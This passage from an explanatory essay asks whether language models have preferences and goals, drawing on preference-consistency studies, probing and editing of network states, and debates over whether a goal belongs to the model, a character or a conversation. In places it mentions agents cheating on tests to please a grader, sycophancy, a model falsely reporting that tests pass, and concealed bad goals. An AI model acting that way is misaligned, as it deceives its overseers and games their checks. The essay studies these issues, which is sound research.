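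| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

A zero in the middle column means the model always picked the same label. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the same bias could determine the model's choice between two nearly identical ones. In the last column, a score of 0.122 on a single comparison would mean the odds between the original two portfolios had changed about fifteenfold. If the odds fell from 15,000:1 to 1,000:1, the model would still almost always choose the same portfolio. The order of a model's preferences is therefore much more stable than their strength.

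Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar weakness when they asked models how much a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, they should pay $20 to swap the clock for the lamp. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers to such questions. But the models were judging a person's preferences, and a model could do that badly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

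Buchanan and Foster also measured each model's attitude to risk. They fitted the utility

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 20, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. With Qwen 3 (8B)'s β of 0.0031, their utilities are about 6.6 and 7.8, so it should take the riskier one. With Ministral 3's β of 0.0114, they are about 2.7 and −3.6, so it should take the safer one. All 12 models were averse to risk, but someone who let a model invest for them could get quite different results depending on which company's model they used.

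The researchers then trained a Llama model to have a β of 0.0045. When they estimated β from its choices between portfolios it had not seen in training, they got 0.00456. Developers can therefore train a model to have a particular attitude to risk, at least for choices like these, which it makes in one token without deliberating.

### Medical decisions and moderate coherence

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied choices in which the model doesn't know what the outcome will be. They gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort, and to two open models. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability *p* that a patient had a certain condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The expected costs are:

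- (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP for diagnosing the condition, where *c*_FP is the cost of a false alarm
- *p* × *c*_FN for ruling it out, where *c*_FN is the cost of missing a sick patient
- *c*_defer for deferring

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed patient and 0.3 for deferring. If *p* is 0.05, ruling out the condition has an expected loss of 0.2 and is the best choice. If *p* is 0.1, that expected loss rises to 0.4, so deferring is better. If *p* is 0.8, the model should diagnose the condition.

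Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions. Given those costs, the models made the best choice in 61 to 82 percent of cases. The models' accounts of their own priorities were a poor guide to their decisions. Given the costs they reported, they made the best choice in only 24 to 60 percent of cases.

Even the higher figures may make the models look more coherent than they are. In some settings, the models deferred almost every time, which fits a near-zero cost of deferring perfectly, whether or not the model weighs its options. Adding a probability to the prompt raised the match to between 85 and 100 percent, but it also raised the fitted cost of deferring, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. If a preference changes when the prompt repeats the model's own estimate, we can't assume it will stay the same in the next prompt.

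### From a stable disposition to a preference

Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, and they clearly found preferences in this sense. But things that don't seem to prefer anything can also have stable dispositions.

Suppose a loaded die is used to choose between two of its faces by rolling it until one of them comes up. If a six is 32 times as likely as a one, the six will win 97 percent of the time, a gap of about 600 Elo points. The die fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, as does a biased coin. But if the numbers on those two faces are swapped, the one starts winning, because the same side of the die is still heavy. Position bias works the same way, because the AI model keeps picking the first option whatever it is. Researchers can detect this by swapping the options, and the preferences that Wang and colleagues report are what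 remains after they correct for position.

A content filter that blocks obscene requests would pass the swapping test, because it lets the clean request through wherever it appears in the pair. Models in Wang and colleagues' experiments strongly avoided obscene questions, and a filter could produce the same pattern. But a filter checks each request against a rule and doesn't weigh the two against each other, so it would still let the clean request through if that request took a hundred times as much work. We can therefore learn more by making the favoured option worse in some other way and seeing when the model switches. The tedium experiment partly does this, because it varied the length of the tasks as well as their type.

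Habits are harder to tell apart from preferences. Someone who always puts on their left shoe first has a stable disposition that depends on which shoe is which. But if the left shoe is under the bed, they will start with the right one and not mind. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may cross the road for tea, ask for it or bring their own. If an agent that picks short lists of Roman numerals also asked for different work, or handed the list to another agent when it could, that would be better evidence that it prefers to avoid tedium than another thousand choices between A and B.

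If a preference is only a ranking that shows up in choices, models have preferences whenever their choices depend on what the options are and stay the same when the options are reordered or reworded. We also need to know what a model will give up to get what it prefers if we want to predict whether it will make an extra effort to get it, or if we think that preferences could matter for AI welfare.

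### Preferences that nobody trained for

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so an aversion to it is surprising.

But rewarding a model for doing a requested task is different from rewarding it for choosing that task over another. A model could learn to sort every list it receives without any training in choosing between lists. Its training would then not determine which list it chooses, much as the CoinRun levels did not determine whether the agent would pursue the coin or the end of the level.

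The reward might also explain the aversion more directly. Only the tedious tasks had right answers. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99 percent of the time, it will get a list of 80 entirely right about 45 percent of the time, but a list of 160 only about 20 percent of the time. Training that rewards only perfect answers could therefore teach a model to favour short lists of conversions but not short sets of metaphors. Nobody has shown that this happened. Researchers could test it with creative tasks that have strict rules and tedious tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong.

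Some of the other preferences are easier to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings led models to avoid unwelcome truths, and safety training is an obvious source of the aversion to obscene and harmful questions.

Text prediction could also explain some of these preferences. People who write about alphabetising files often complain about it, and a model that learned to predict their writing may have picked up the attitude. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models have similar utilities because their training text overlaps. The same overlap could explain why Wang and colleagues' 20 models had such similar tastes. Wang and colleagues had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from text prediction and which from later training.

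Comparing saved copies of a single model from different stages of training, like the copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, would help distinguish these explanations. If the base model already avoids tedious tasks, the aversion probably comes from human writing. If the aversion appears only during reinforcement learning on tasks with right answers, the reward probably contributed to it, even if no developer intended that.

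## Goals as states inside the network

According to representationalism, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, having a mental state requires an internal representation with the right functional role. To want the tests to pass, a coding agent needs a state that represents the tests passing and affects the agent the way desires do. A model that avoids a tedious list might have a state that represents tedium and counts against any task that involves it, or it might have many unrelated quirks that happen to favour short lists. On this view, whether the model has a desire at all depends partly on which of these is true.

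Representationalists think behaviour isn't enough to show that a system has goals, because a system with no goal states inside it, such as Block's machine, which looks up every reply, could behave the same way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds two practical reasons to look inside. An agent may fail because it lacks an ability rather than a goal, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well whenever that is useful to it.

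### Four conditions for an internal goal

Representationalists disagree about the details, but we can turn their main ideas into four conditions. A state inside a system is a goal if:

- It carries information about a target outcome.
- It directs behaviour together with the system's beliefs.
- Changing it redirects the system's behaviour but leaves its competence intact.
- It can go unfulfilled.

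A cat detector carries information in a straightforward way, by being active when there are cats. A desire for ice cream carries information about the outcome the person's actions are aimed at, even though it doesn't show that any ice cream is nearby. Someone who could read such a state in a system would learn which outcome the system is pursuing.

The action a goal leads to depends on what the system believes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the usual principle that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. An agent that wants the tests to pass, for example, will edit whichever file it thinks contains the fault. A state that produces the same edit whatever the agent believes is more like a reflex than a goal.

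A traditional chess program shows what it means to redirect a system without making it less competent. The program searches through possible moves and uses a formula to score the positions they lead to. If we reverse the sign of the formula, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. If we damage the search instead, the program will play badly, because the search is something it needs to win, but not its goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from systems that only appear to have one.

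The last condition separates desires from beliefs. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* says the function of beliefs is to fit the world, and the function of desires is to make the world fit them. If the tests are failing, an agent that believes they pass is mistaken, while an agent that wants them to pass has made no mistake but still has to get them to pass.

A thermostat with a dial meets all four conditions. The dial's position shows the target temperature, it works together with the thermometer, turning it makes the device maintain a different temperature equally well, and the target goes unmet if the heater breaks. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. But DQN might not meet the conditions, because it can learn to take a key without representing the chest that the key opens. Since it would be odd to conclude that the thermostat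 has a goal and DQN doesn't, the conditions are better understood as a test for one way of having a goal, in which the system represents the outcome it pursues.

### Is a desire something that steers or something that teaches?

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, thought that the mind works by using internal representations that are much like sentences. Philosophers often explain the idea with boxes. If "the door is open" is in your belief box, you may walk through the door, and if it is in your desire box, you may get up and open it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that a "box" is a placeholder for a functional role, which psychologists would have to discover.

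The most widely held theory is that the role of a desire is to produce action. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes two other theories, that desire is essentially pleasure and that it is essentially a kind of learning. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly defend the learning theory, on which you desire something for its own sake if you have a learning system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely.

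*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) illustrates the reward theory with two dancers. Ella steps forward with her left foot, Louis steps back with his right, and she smiles at him. Seeing the smile makes a signal in Louis's brain more likely, and the signal strengthens the link between seeing Ella's step and making his own. On the reward theory, this feature of his learning system is Louis's desire for people to smile at him. Altehenger and colleagues conclude that AI systems that learn from reward, such as a self-driving taxi that learns from its profits, can have desires too.

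If a coding agent's weights no longer change after release, no learning signal follows when it gets its tests to pass. Read strictly, the theory has the strange implication that the agent lost all its intrinsic desires when its developers stopped training it, even though it behaves exactly as it did the day before. Suppose an injury left Louis unable to learn from rewards, but he still crossed the room to make Ella smile. Most people would say that he still wanted her to smile.

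*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) offers a version that may avoid this. On this theory, to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding, and a frozen network can still make predictions. But developers can release a model without the part that predicted reward during training, because the model doesn't need it to choose its outputs. Even if they keep that part, its predictions may not match what the system does, as happened with the CoinRun player and its critic.

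A frozen model may still learn within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein use this point to answer a similar objection about belief, namely that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to evidence. A model can do this within a session by learning from examples in its prompt. An agent that repeats whatever worked an hour ago may also have a temporary form of reward learning. To show this, researchers would need evidence that representing an action's success makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

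The reward theory is also hard to apply during training. A checker's score changes a coding agent's weights whether or not anything in the network represents the tests passing. If we count whatever earns reward as the thing desired, we have to say that the CoinRun player wanted the coin even though it ran past it. Fodor's approach seems better for working out a released model's goals, because it identifies them with the states that steer the model now. The learning that Schroeder and Arpaly describe may explain how the model came to have those states.

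### Reading a network and editing it

Researchers look for internal states in two main ways. They train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. They also run interventions, in which they change that activity and check whether the network's output changes as expected.

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of Othello moves, became the standard example because researchers used both methods on it. The probe's low error rate alone didn't show that the model represented the board. The model's activity might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from those moves. Researchers ruled this out by editing the activity. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even for some boards that no legal game could produce. Memorised games can't easily explain the model's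 success either. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that a model trained only on games that began with three of them did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes which moves it treats as legal. This is good evidence that the model has something like a belief about the board. It isn't evidence of a goal, since the model learned to predict legal moves, not to win, and it still predicts legal moves after the edit. To find a goal, researchers would need an edit that made the model use the same board representation for a different purpose.

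### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model turned an input into an output. Goldstein and Levinstein report that, when the model wrote poetry, activity representing possible rhyming words appeared before it wrote the line leading to them. For example, if the first line of a couplet ends in "night", the model might select "light" and then write a line that can end with that word.

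This state meets several of the conditions for a goal. It carries information about how the line will end, and it can go unfulfilled if the model fails partway through the line. If replacing "light" with "bright" leads the model to write an equally good line ending in "bright", then changing the state also redirects the model without impairing its ability to write poetry.

However, someone can give up a plan without giving up the goal it serves. Suppose the user interrupts to forbid the word "light". If the model switches to "sight", it was using "light" to make a rhyme. If it keeps trying to work "light" in, the word looks more like a goal in its own right. The planned word is probably best described as a subgoal that lasts for one line. We can infer little from it about whether the model has any goal that lasts longer than the poem.

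It can also be unclear whose plan an internal state represents. A base model will predict a human poet's next line better if it infers which rhyme the poet has in mind, so its internal state could be a belief about the poet's plan. When the model writes the poem itself, the same state guides its own words, so a prediction about someone else may come to work as the model's own plan.

### Looking for a goal on a grid

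*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* tested both the behaviour and the internal representations of a language-model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, the model that was drawn to useless keys on its way to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

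The model was shown the whole grid because hiding part of it made failures hard to interpret. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends when part of the grid was hidden.

Judged by its behavior, the model looked goal-directed but fallible. On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. On the grid that had two equally short routes, adding a useless key lowered the rate at which the model reached the goal from 75.5 percent to 71.4 percent.

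The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activity just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple probe limited to a weighted sum of the activity got 39.1 percent of squares right, while a small neural network got 75.7 percent. The better probe correctly labelled the goal's square 83 to 99 percent of the time, but it often labelled the surrounding squares as the goal too. When it had to pick a single square for the goal, its choice was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at identifying walls.

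The researchers used these maps to check whether the model's wrong moves would have been correct if its map were accurate. Suppose the goal is to the right, but the network's map puts it directly above. Moving up is then a mistake on the real grid but correct on the map. On average, about 58 percent of the model's wrong moves were correct on the decoded map.

This looks like good evidence that the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map, but some of the faults were probably in the probe. On the decoded map, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were correct, compared with about 87 percent on the real grid. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the model must have had information that the probe missed. The moves matched the decoded map better when the researchers allowed the probe up to ten possible squares for the model and for the goal, but this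 also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

They also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activity. Their decoder had to name all ten at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its earlier guesses. Some of the results were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly on the map | About 75% | About 60% | – |
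| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the network's activity represents from the layout of the grid towards the next move. The five-move result is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems, because routes often continue in a straight line and a decoder could beat random guessing just by learning that pattern.

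Finally, they ran the model on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of either the model or the goal, and copied activity from one run into the other. The network processes its input in a series of layers. Copying a single layer's activity didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always changed it. But copying all the layers replaces most of what the network has computed about the grid or its next move, so it is a bit like giving the model the other grid, and it doesn't identify a state that represents the goal.

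Even a perfect map of the grid wouldn't show that the model had the goal of reaching the square, because a model told to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. The probe therefore found something like a belief about the square's location, which doesn't explain why the model goes there. Researchers could look for the explanation by giving the model the same grids with instructions to reach the square or to avoid it. If some internal state differed between the two cases, and swapping it reversed what the model did, that state would be a much better candidate for the goal. Testing other models and tasks would also help, since this study used one fairly small model at a low reasoning setting.

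### Keeping a log of a network's thoughts

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability. A proposition is what a sentence such as "the tests pass" expresses, and beliefs and desires are attitudes towards propositions. Interpretability researchers often look for concepts, but we most need to know which propositions a system represents and what attitudes it has towards them. If the concepts of deleting and of tests are both active in a coding agent, it could be representing "delete the tests" or "don't delete the tests". Even if we knew it was representing the tests as deleted, we wouldn't know whether it believed that someone had deleted them or was aiming to delete them.

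Chalmers proposes a thought logger, a program that would take a full description of a network and list its attitudes over time. For a chess-playing network, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

Current methods are better at finding and editing a model's beliefs than its goals. Researchers have edited a model so that its answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including when it gives travel advice, though it still doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome. Nobody has an equally well-established way to edit a goal. Researchers also need correct labels to train a probe. These are easy to get for an Othello board, but labeling a model's goals requires already knowing them. Researchers could train models to have known goals, as Højmark and colleagues did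 to check their test, but a probe trained on those models might miss goals that developed by accident.

Other methods break a network's activity into millions of separate features. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified that feature, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had the goal of flattering anyone, because a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its features and sometimes includes explicit goals, but it is often inaccurate about how the model reached its answer.

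A deeper obstacle is that there may be no state to find. The CoinRun player might have many separate habits, such as jumping right over a certain kind of gap or dodging right around a certain enemy. Together these habits would take it to the end of the level even if nothing in the network represented the end of the level. If the network instead represented the goal by a pattern of activity across many layers, the pattern may be hard to find, but some single edit would change the system's target in every situation. With only separate habits, researchers would have to change them one by one.

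Chalmers thinks that a system can have goals and beliefs even if it isn't built around them. He may be right, but a thought logger couldn't find a goal in such a system by locating a state that represents it. It would have to infer the goal from how the whole network behaves, and someone would again have to decide which goals to consider.

Language-model agents probably have more than separate habits, at least for goals that come from a prompt. If we told the model on the grid to reach the key instead of the goal square, it would presumably do so using the same map and the same skills. Something in its activity must therefore reflect which target it was given. But we can't remove a goal the model acquired in training, such as its weak attraction to keys, by changing a sentence in the prompt. Nobody asked for these goals, and they may be the hardest to find.

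### Behaviour or structure?

People on AI alignment forums have argued over whether goal-directedness depends on a system's behaviour or its internal structure. Those who favoured behaviour argued that people care about goal-directedness because it helps them predict whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends only on what the system does. On this view, two systems that always behave the same way are equally dangerous, so they should count as equally goal-directed.

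Critics replied that goals cause behaviour. A disease is not the same thing as its symptoms, even if a nurse may have to deal only with the symptoms. They also thought it was a mistake to base the concept of a goal on pairs of systems that behave identically in every possible situation, because we are likely to meet only systems that have behaved alike so far. For example, the full AlphaGo system looks ahead through many possible games, while one of its networks can play well without looking ahead. It might be hard to tell them apart by watching ordinary games, but knowing which is which would help us predict how each will handle an unusual position.

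*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a later defence of the behavioural side, accepts part of this. It maintains that we really care about a range of behaviours, but says that checking for goal-directedness will probably require knowing a system's structure, since that may be the only practical way to predict what it will do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* keeps both senses of the term and treats each as a separate question.

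In practice, the two sides now agree about most of the research worth doing. They still disagree about a system that reliably reaches an outcome through hundreds of separate habits. The behavioural side can say that it has a goal, and the structural side can say that it only seems to. The behavioural side has the better claim, because the habits do make the system pursue the outcome, and we can judge its actions by whether they help. But its structure helps us predict how far that pursuit will extend. Suppose researchers found a state in a coding agent that represented the grader's approval, and editing it made the agent seek the user's approval instead. They should expect the unedited agent to find ways of pleasing the grader that it never used in training. They would have less reason to expect this of an agent with a few hundred separate tricks, even if both agents had cheated on the same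 tests.

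## Whether the goal belongs to the model, the character or the conversation

Researchers who ask how far an agent's pursuit of a goal extends must also decide what counts as one agent. Suppose a chatbot plays chess with a user and tries to win. In a separate conversation, another user asks it to write a letter that pretends to come from a bank, and it refuses. The same network produced both responses. Perhaps a single agent wanted both to win at chess and to avoid helping with fraud, or perhaps there were two agents with one goal each. The bearer of a goal is whatever we attribute the goal to, and with a language model, there are several candidates.

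### The argument from instability

Some people think there is no bearer at all, because what a language model seems to want depends too much on how someone talks to it. Their argument runs:

1. A system has a goal only if the goal guides its behaviour across a range of circumstances.
2. Small changes to a prompt change what a language model seems to be after.
3. So a language model has no goals.

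Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

The first premise seems right if it means only that a goal has to guide behaviour past obstacles for as long as the system has it. Behaviour can vary a lot while the goal behind it stays the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about personas, the traits and values that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, and still have one persona if their values are consistent. A goal also doesn't have to last long. Someone running for a bus wants to catch it, even if they stop wanting to a minute later when they remember it's Sunday.

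The second premise covers two different kinds of change. Replacing "play to win" with "let me win" changes only a few words, but it is a new instruction, and an employee who changes course when the boss asks isn't unstable. The damaging changes are those that shouldn't matter, such as listing the same answers in a different order. Khan and colleagues found that such changes sometimes alter a model's answers to questions about values. More capable models tend to choose more consistently, though. So the premise is true of only some apparent goals.

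Even if both premises were true of everything a model does, the conclusion would follow only for the model as a whole. A telephone line carries thousands of conflicting opinions every day, which shows that the line has no opinions, but not that the callers have none.

### Four candidates

To compare the possible bearers, we can ask what persists in each, what could thwart it, and what someone could retrain.

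| Bearer | What persists | What can be thwarted | What could be retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | The weights, until developers change them | Only aims that show up in nearly every conversation, if there are any | The weights themselves |
| A character, such as the helpful assistant | Values and traits that can return in many conversations | What the character tries to do, such as help a user | Its values, or how readily the network plays it |
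| A single conversation | The transcript and the internal states computed from it | The task at hand, such as winning this game | Nothing directly, though a new message can redirect it |
| An agent with tools and memory | Notes, files and standing instructions | Projects that last for days or weeks | The network inside it, while its notes need only editing |

The computer that runs the model is a poor candidate for what has the goal. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that servers in New York, Texas and California may process successive steps of one conversation, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. If the goal of winning our chess game belonged to a machine, it could belong to a different one after every move.

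In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. A thread is a series of model runs, each of which picks up the conversation where the previous run left off. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the view that we talk to the model itself, partly because the model doesn't change during a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. The second reason is close to the instability argument, but Chalmers uses it to choose a bearer rather than to conclude that there isn't one.

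The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores some of its internal activity at each token and draws on it later. For example, when Claude was asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and stored activity carried the planned rhyme, "rabbit", to the end of the line.

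Suppose another model takes over after the words "His hunger". It receives the words but not the first model's stored activity, so it may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds in succession, whereas on Chalmers's view the same thread continues.

Which of them is right may matter less for some goals than for others. If a new model takes over our chess game at move 20, the transcript shows which side it is playing, and it can keep trying to win. But it may abandon an attack that the first model was preparing and hadn't mentioned. A written goal can survive a change of model much more easily than one that exists only in the network's activity.

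### Is it all role-play?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. In this account, the network and the procedure that picks each token together form a simulator that can play a vast range of characters. A character can seem to have goals if the simulator plays it convincingly. The simulator has no goals of its own and isn't secretly using the characters to pursue any.

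Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of 20 questions. You ask a chatbot to think of an object, question it for a while, then give up and ask for the answer. Suppose it says "a teapot". If you make it generate that last reply again, it may say "a lamp", which fits its earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on an object. They think a chatbot likewise keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

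They were writing about base models and say it is unclear how well the account applies after reinforcement learning. They also note that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it in a hidden note. Coding agents do something similar when they write out a plan and then follow it.

More recent work suggests that the characters are also more stable than the teapot. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for the usual assistant character in the internal activity of language models. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and found that the roles differed mainly in how close they were to the ordinary assistant. Models can still drift away from the assistant character. A Llama model did so gradually in a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. In another conversation, a model came to describe itself as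 conscious, but stopped when the researchers kept its activity near the assistant end of the scale.

Beckmann and Butlin then tested how such a character lasts from one reply to the next. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to claim consciousness, and edited only the activity stored from its own earlier replies, leaving the transcript unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited one always called itself a language model. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a character lasts partly through the activity stored from the model's earlier replies in that character.

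Preferences can depend on the character too. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but the same pattern became strong for phishing when the model took on a malicious character. The weights enable the model to rank tasks, but this ranking seems to belong to the character.

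Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a character is a single mind wherever it appears. If a user grows attached to a character, loses the account, and coaxes the same character out of the same model again, it is natural to say that the user has got it back. The main objection is that no memories carry over from the first conversation to the second. Another difficulty is that if two copies of the helpful assistant play each other at chess, a single mind would want both White and Black to win. It seems better to attribute the goal of winning to each conversation separately, and helpfulness to the character they share.

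None of this shows that a role-played goal is merely pretend. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part. An actor who plays a jewel thief puts the jewels back after the show. We would call it theft if the actor took them home, and climbed out of a window to do so when the stage door was locked.

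Sometimes a character is only a role the assistant is playing. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model pushed much further into the character does not. In the first case, the assistant is trying to tell a good story, and Voldemort's ambitions matter only within it. We can often tell whether the assistant's goal or the character's is guiding the model by seeing what it does when the two conflict.

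### A new agent each time, or one lasting aim

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the instability argument, one of which is that each session produces a different agent. On this view, the agent in a chess session has no interest in poetry but wants to beat you, which explains why it makes good moves in a difficult game.

This reply works only if we limit how finely we divide a system into agents. If we could posit a new agent whenever the behaviour changed, nothing would count as unstable. A chess model that builds up an attack for ten moves and then gives away its queen has probably blundered, and it would be silly to explain the move by positing a second agent that wanted to lose.

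Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for bearers whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman propose that chatbot sessions tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also have whatever goals the prompt gives them. This fits both the chess game and the refusal, but it fits less well when a model gradually comes to talk as if it were conscious, since perhaps nobody asked it to.

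The second reply is that there is a stable aim, such as pleasing the user. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that it loves chess and another that it finds games dull. It may be flattering both of them. If so, its inconsistency is evidence of lying, which requires beliefs and goals.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is hard to check. If you know that a dog wants food, you can work out where it thinks the food is by watching where it goes. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. If it contradicts itself and only produces text, we may be unable to tell which statement it believes. An agent with tools gives us more evidence. If it reports that all the tests pass and then goes back to fix a failing one, its actions show that it did not believe its report.

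The refusal counts against the idea that the model aims to please the user, since the stranger wanted the letter. Perhaps the model aims to please its developers or whoever graded its answers in training. But if researchers can name a new audience after every failure, the hypothesis doesn't predict much. Højmark and colleagues give the grader and the user conflicting preferences, which is a better test because researchers have to specify the audience first.

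### Desires with and without a prefix

Chalmers says that the entities we talk to have "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not it has real desires. Chalmers borrows this criterion from Dennett without adopting it as a theory of what desires are. People can then discuss the chess player's goals without first settling a dispute in the philosophy of mind. The definition is very permissive, as Chalmers accepts, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-desire to cover the floor.

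Critics object that the prefix "quasi-" hides the differences we need to know about. You can expect a colleague who wants the tests to pass to remember the problem tomorrow, to care about it however you phrase the request, and perhaps to be annoyed when the tests fail. A coding agent may meet only the second expectation. Someone told that the agent "quasi-wants the tests to pass" learns that something may be different, but not what. A vague prefix could also lead people to assume that the resemblance continues in situations where nobody has checked it.

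This is a good objection to calling something a quasi-desire and saying no more about it, but not to the definition itself, which Chalmers introduced to postpone a question rather than to describe how AI systems differ from people. Anyone who uses the word can still add that a particular quasi-desire lasts until the session ends and disappears if the user mentions a deadline.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing beliefs and desires to language models in full. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the argument, Cappelen and Dever start from what the models can plainly do, such as answer questions and make suggestions, and conclude that the models have the beliefs and desires that go with these abilities, without first choosing a theory of desire and checking whether a model satisfies it.

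We treat people in much the same way, accepting that a stranger has suggested a restaurant without examining the stranger's internal representations. But a speaking clock also answers a question, and we don't credit it with wanting to help. A chatbot differs from the clock because it can notice that you dislike its first suggestion and try another. The instability argument is about how reliable such abilities are, so pointing to them doesn't completely answer it. Pointing to them also doesn't tell us whether the desire belongs to the network, the assistant or the conversation, since we could say that any of the three made the suggestion.

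*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more modest position that our habit of saying models know or want things gives us some reason to accept these claims, though further evidence could overturn them. The argument applies only to states that don't require much of a system, such as beliefs and desires, and the paper recommends more caution about consciousness.

### The chess game and the refusal

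The views give different accounts of the two sessions:

| View | What it attributes | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Instability argument | No goal in either session | Nothing |
| Role-play | An apparent goal of winning, and an apparent concern about fraud | The characters, with no goals behind them |
| Quasi-desires | A quasi-desire to win, and a quasi-desire not to help with fraud | Two conversation threads |
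| A new agent in each session | A desire to win, and a desire to avoid harm | Two agents |
| One lasting aim | A desire to please someone, which leads to both responses | Whatever the sessions share, most plausibly the network |
| Full attribution | Real desires in both sessions | Whatever is playing and refusing, which the argument leaves open |

We can learn more by continuing the conversations. Suppose the chess player's opponent writes, "It's my daughter's turn now, she's six, please let her win." If the model starts leaving its pieces undefended, winning was only a means of giving the user the game they had asked for, and the deeper goal was to help. That fits the assistant character better than an agent that exists to win at chess. If the model keeps playing to win while claiming to go easy on her, the simpler description, that it is trying to win, was right.

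In the other session, the stranger might reword the request for the same letter. If the model refuses every version and offers help with an honest letter instead, avoiding fraud is a good candidate for a goal. If it refuses only when the word "bank" appears, it has something closer to a filter.

### Agents that remember

The case for attributing goals seems much stronger for language-model agents, since they can work through a long task and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications: an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the training that shapes its values leaves only shallow dispositions.

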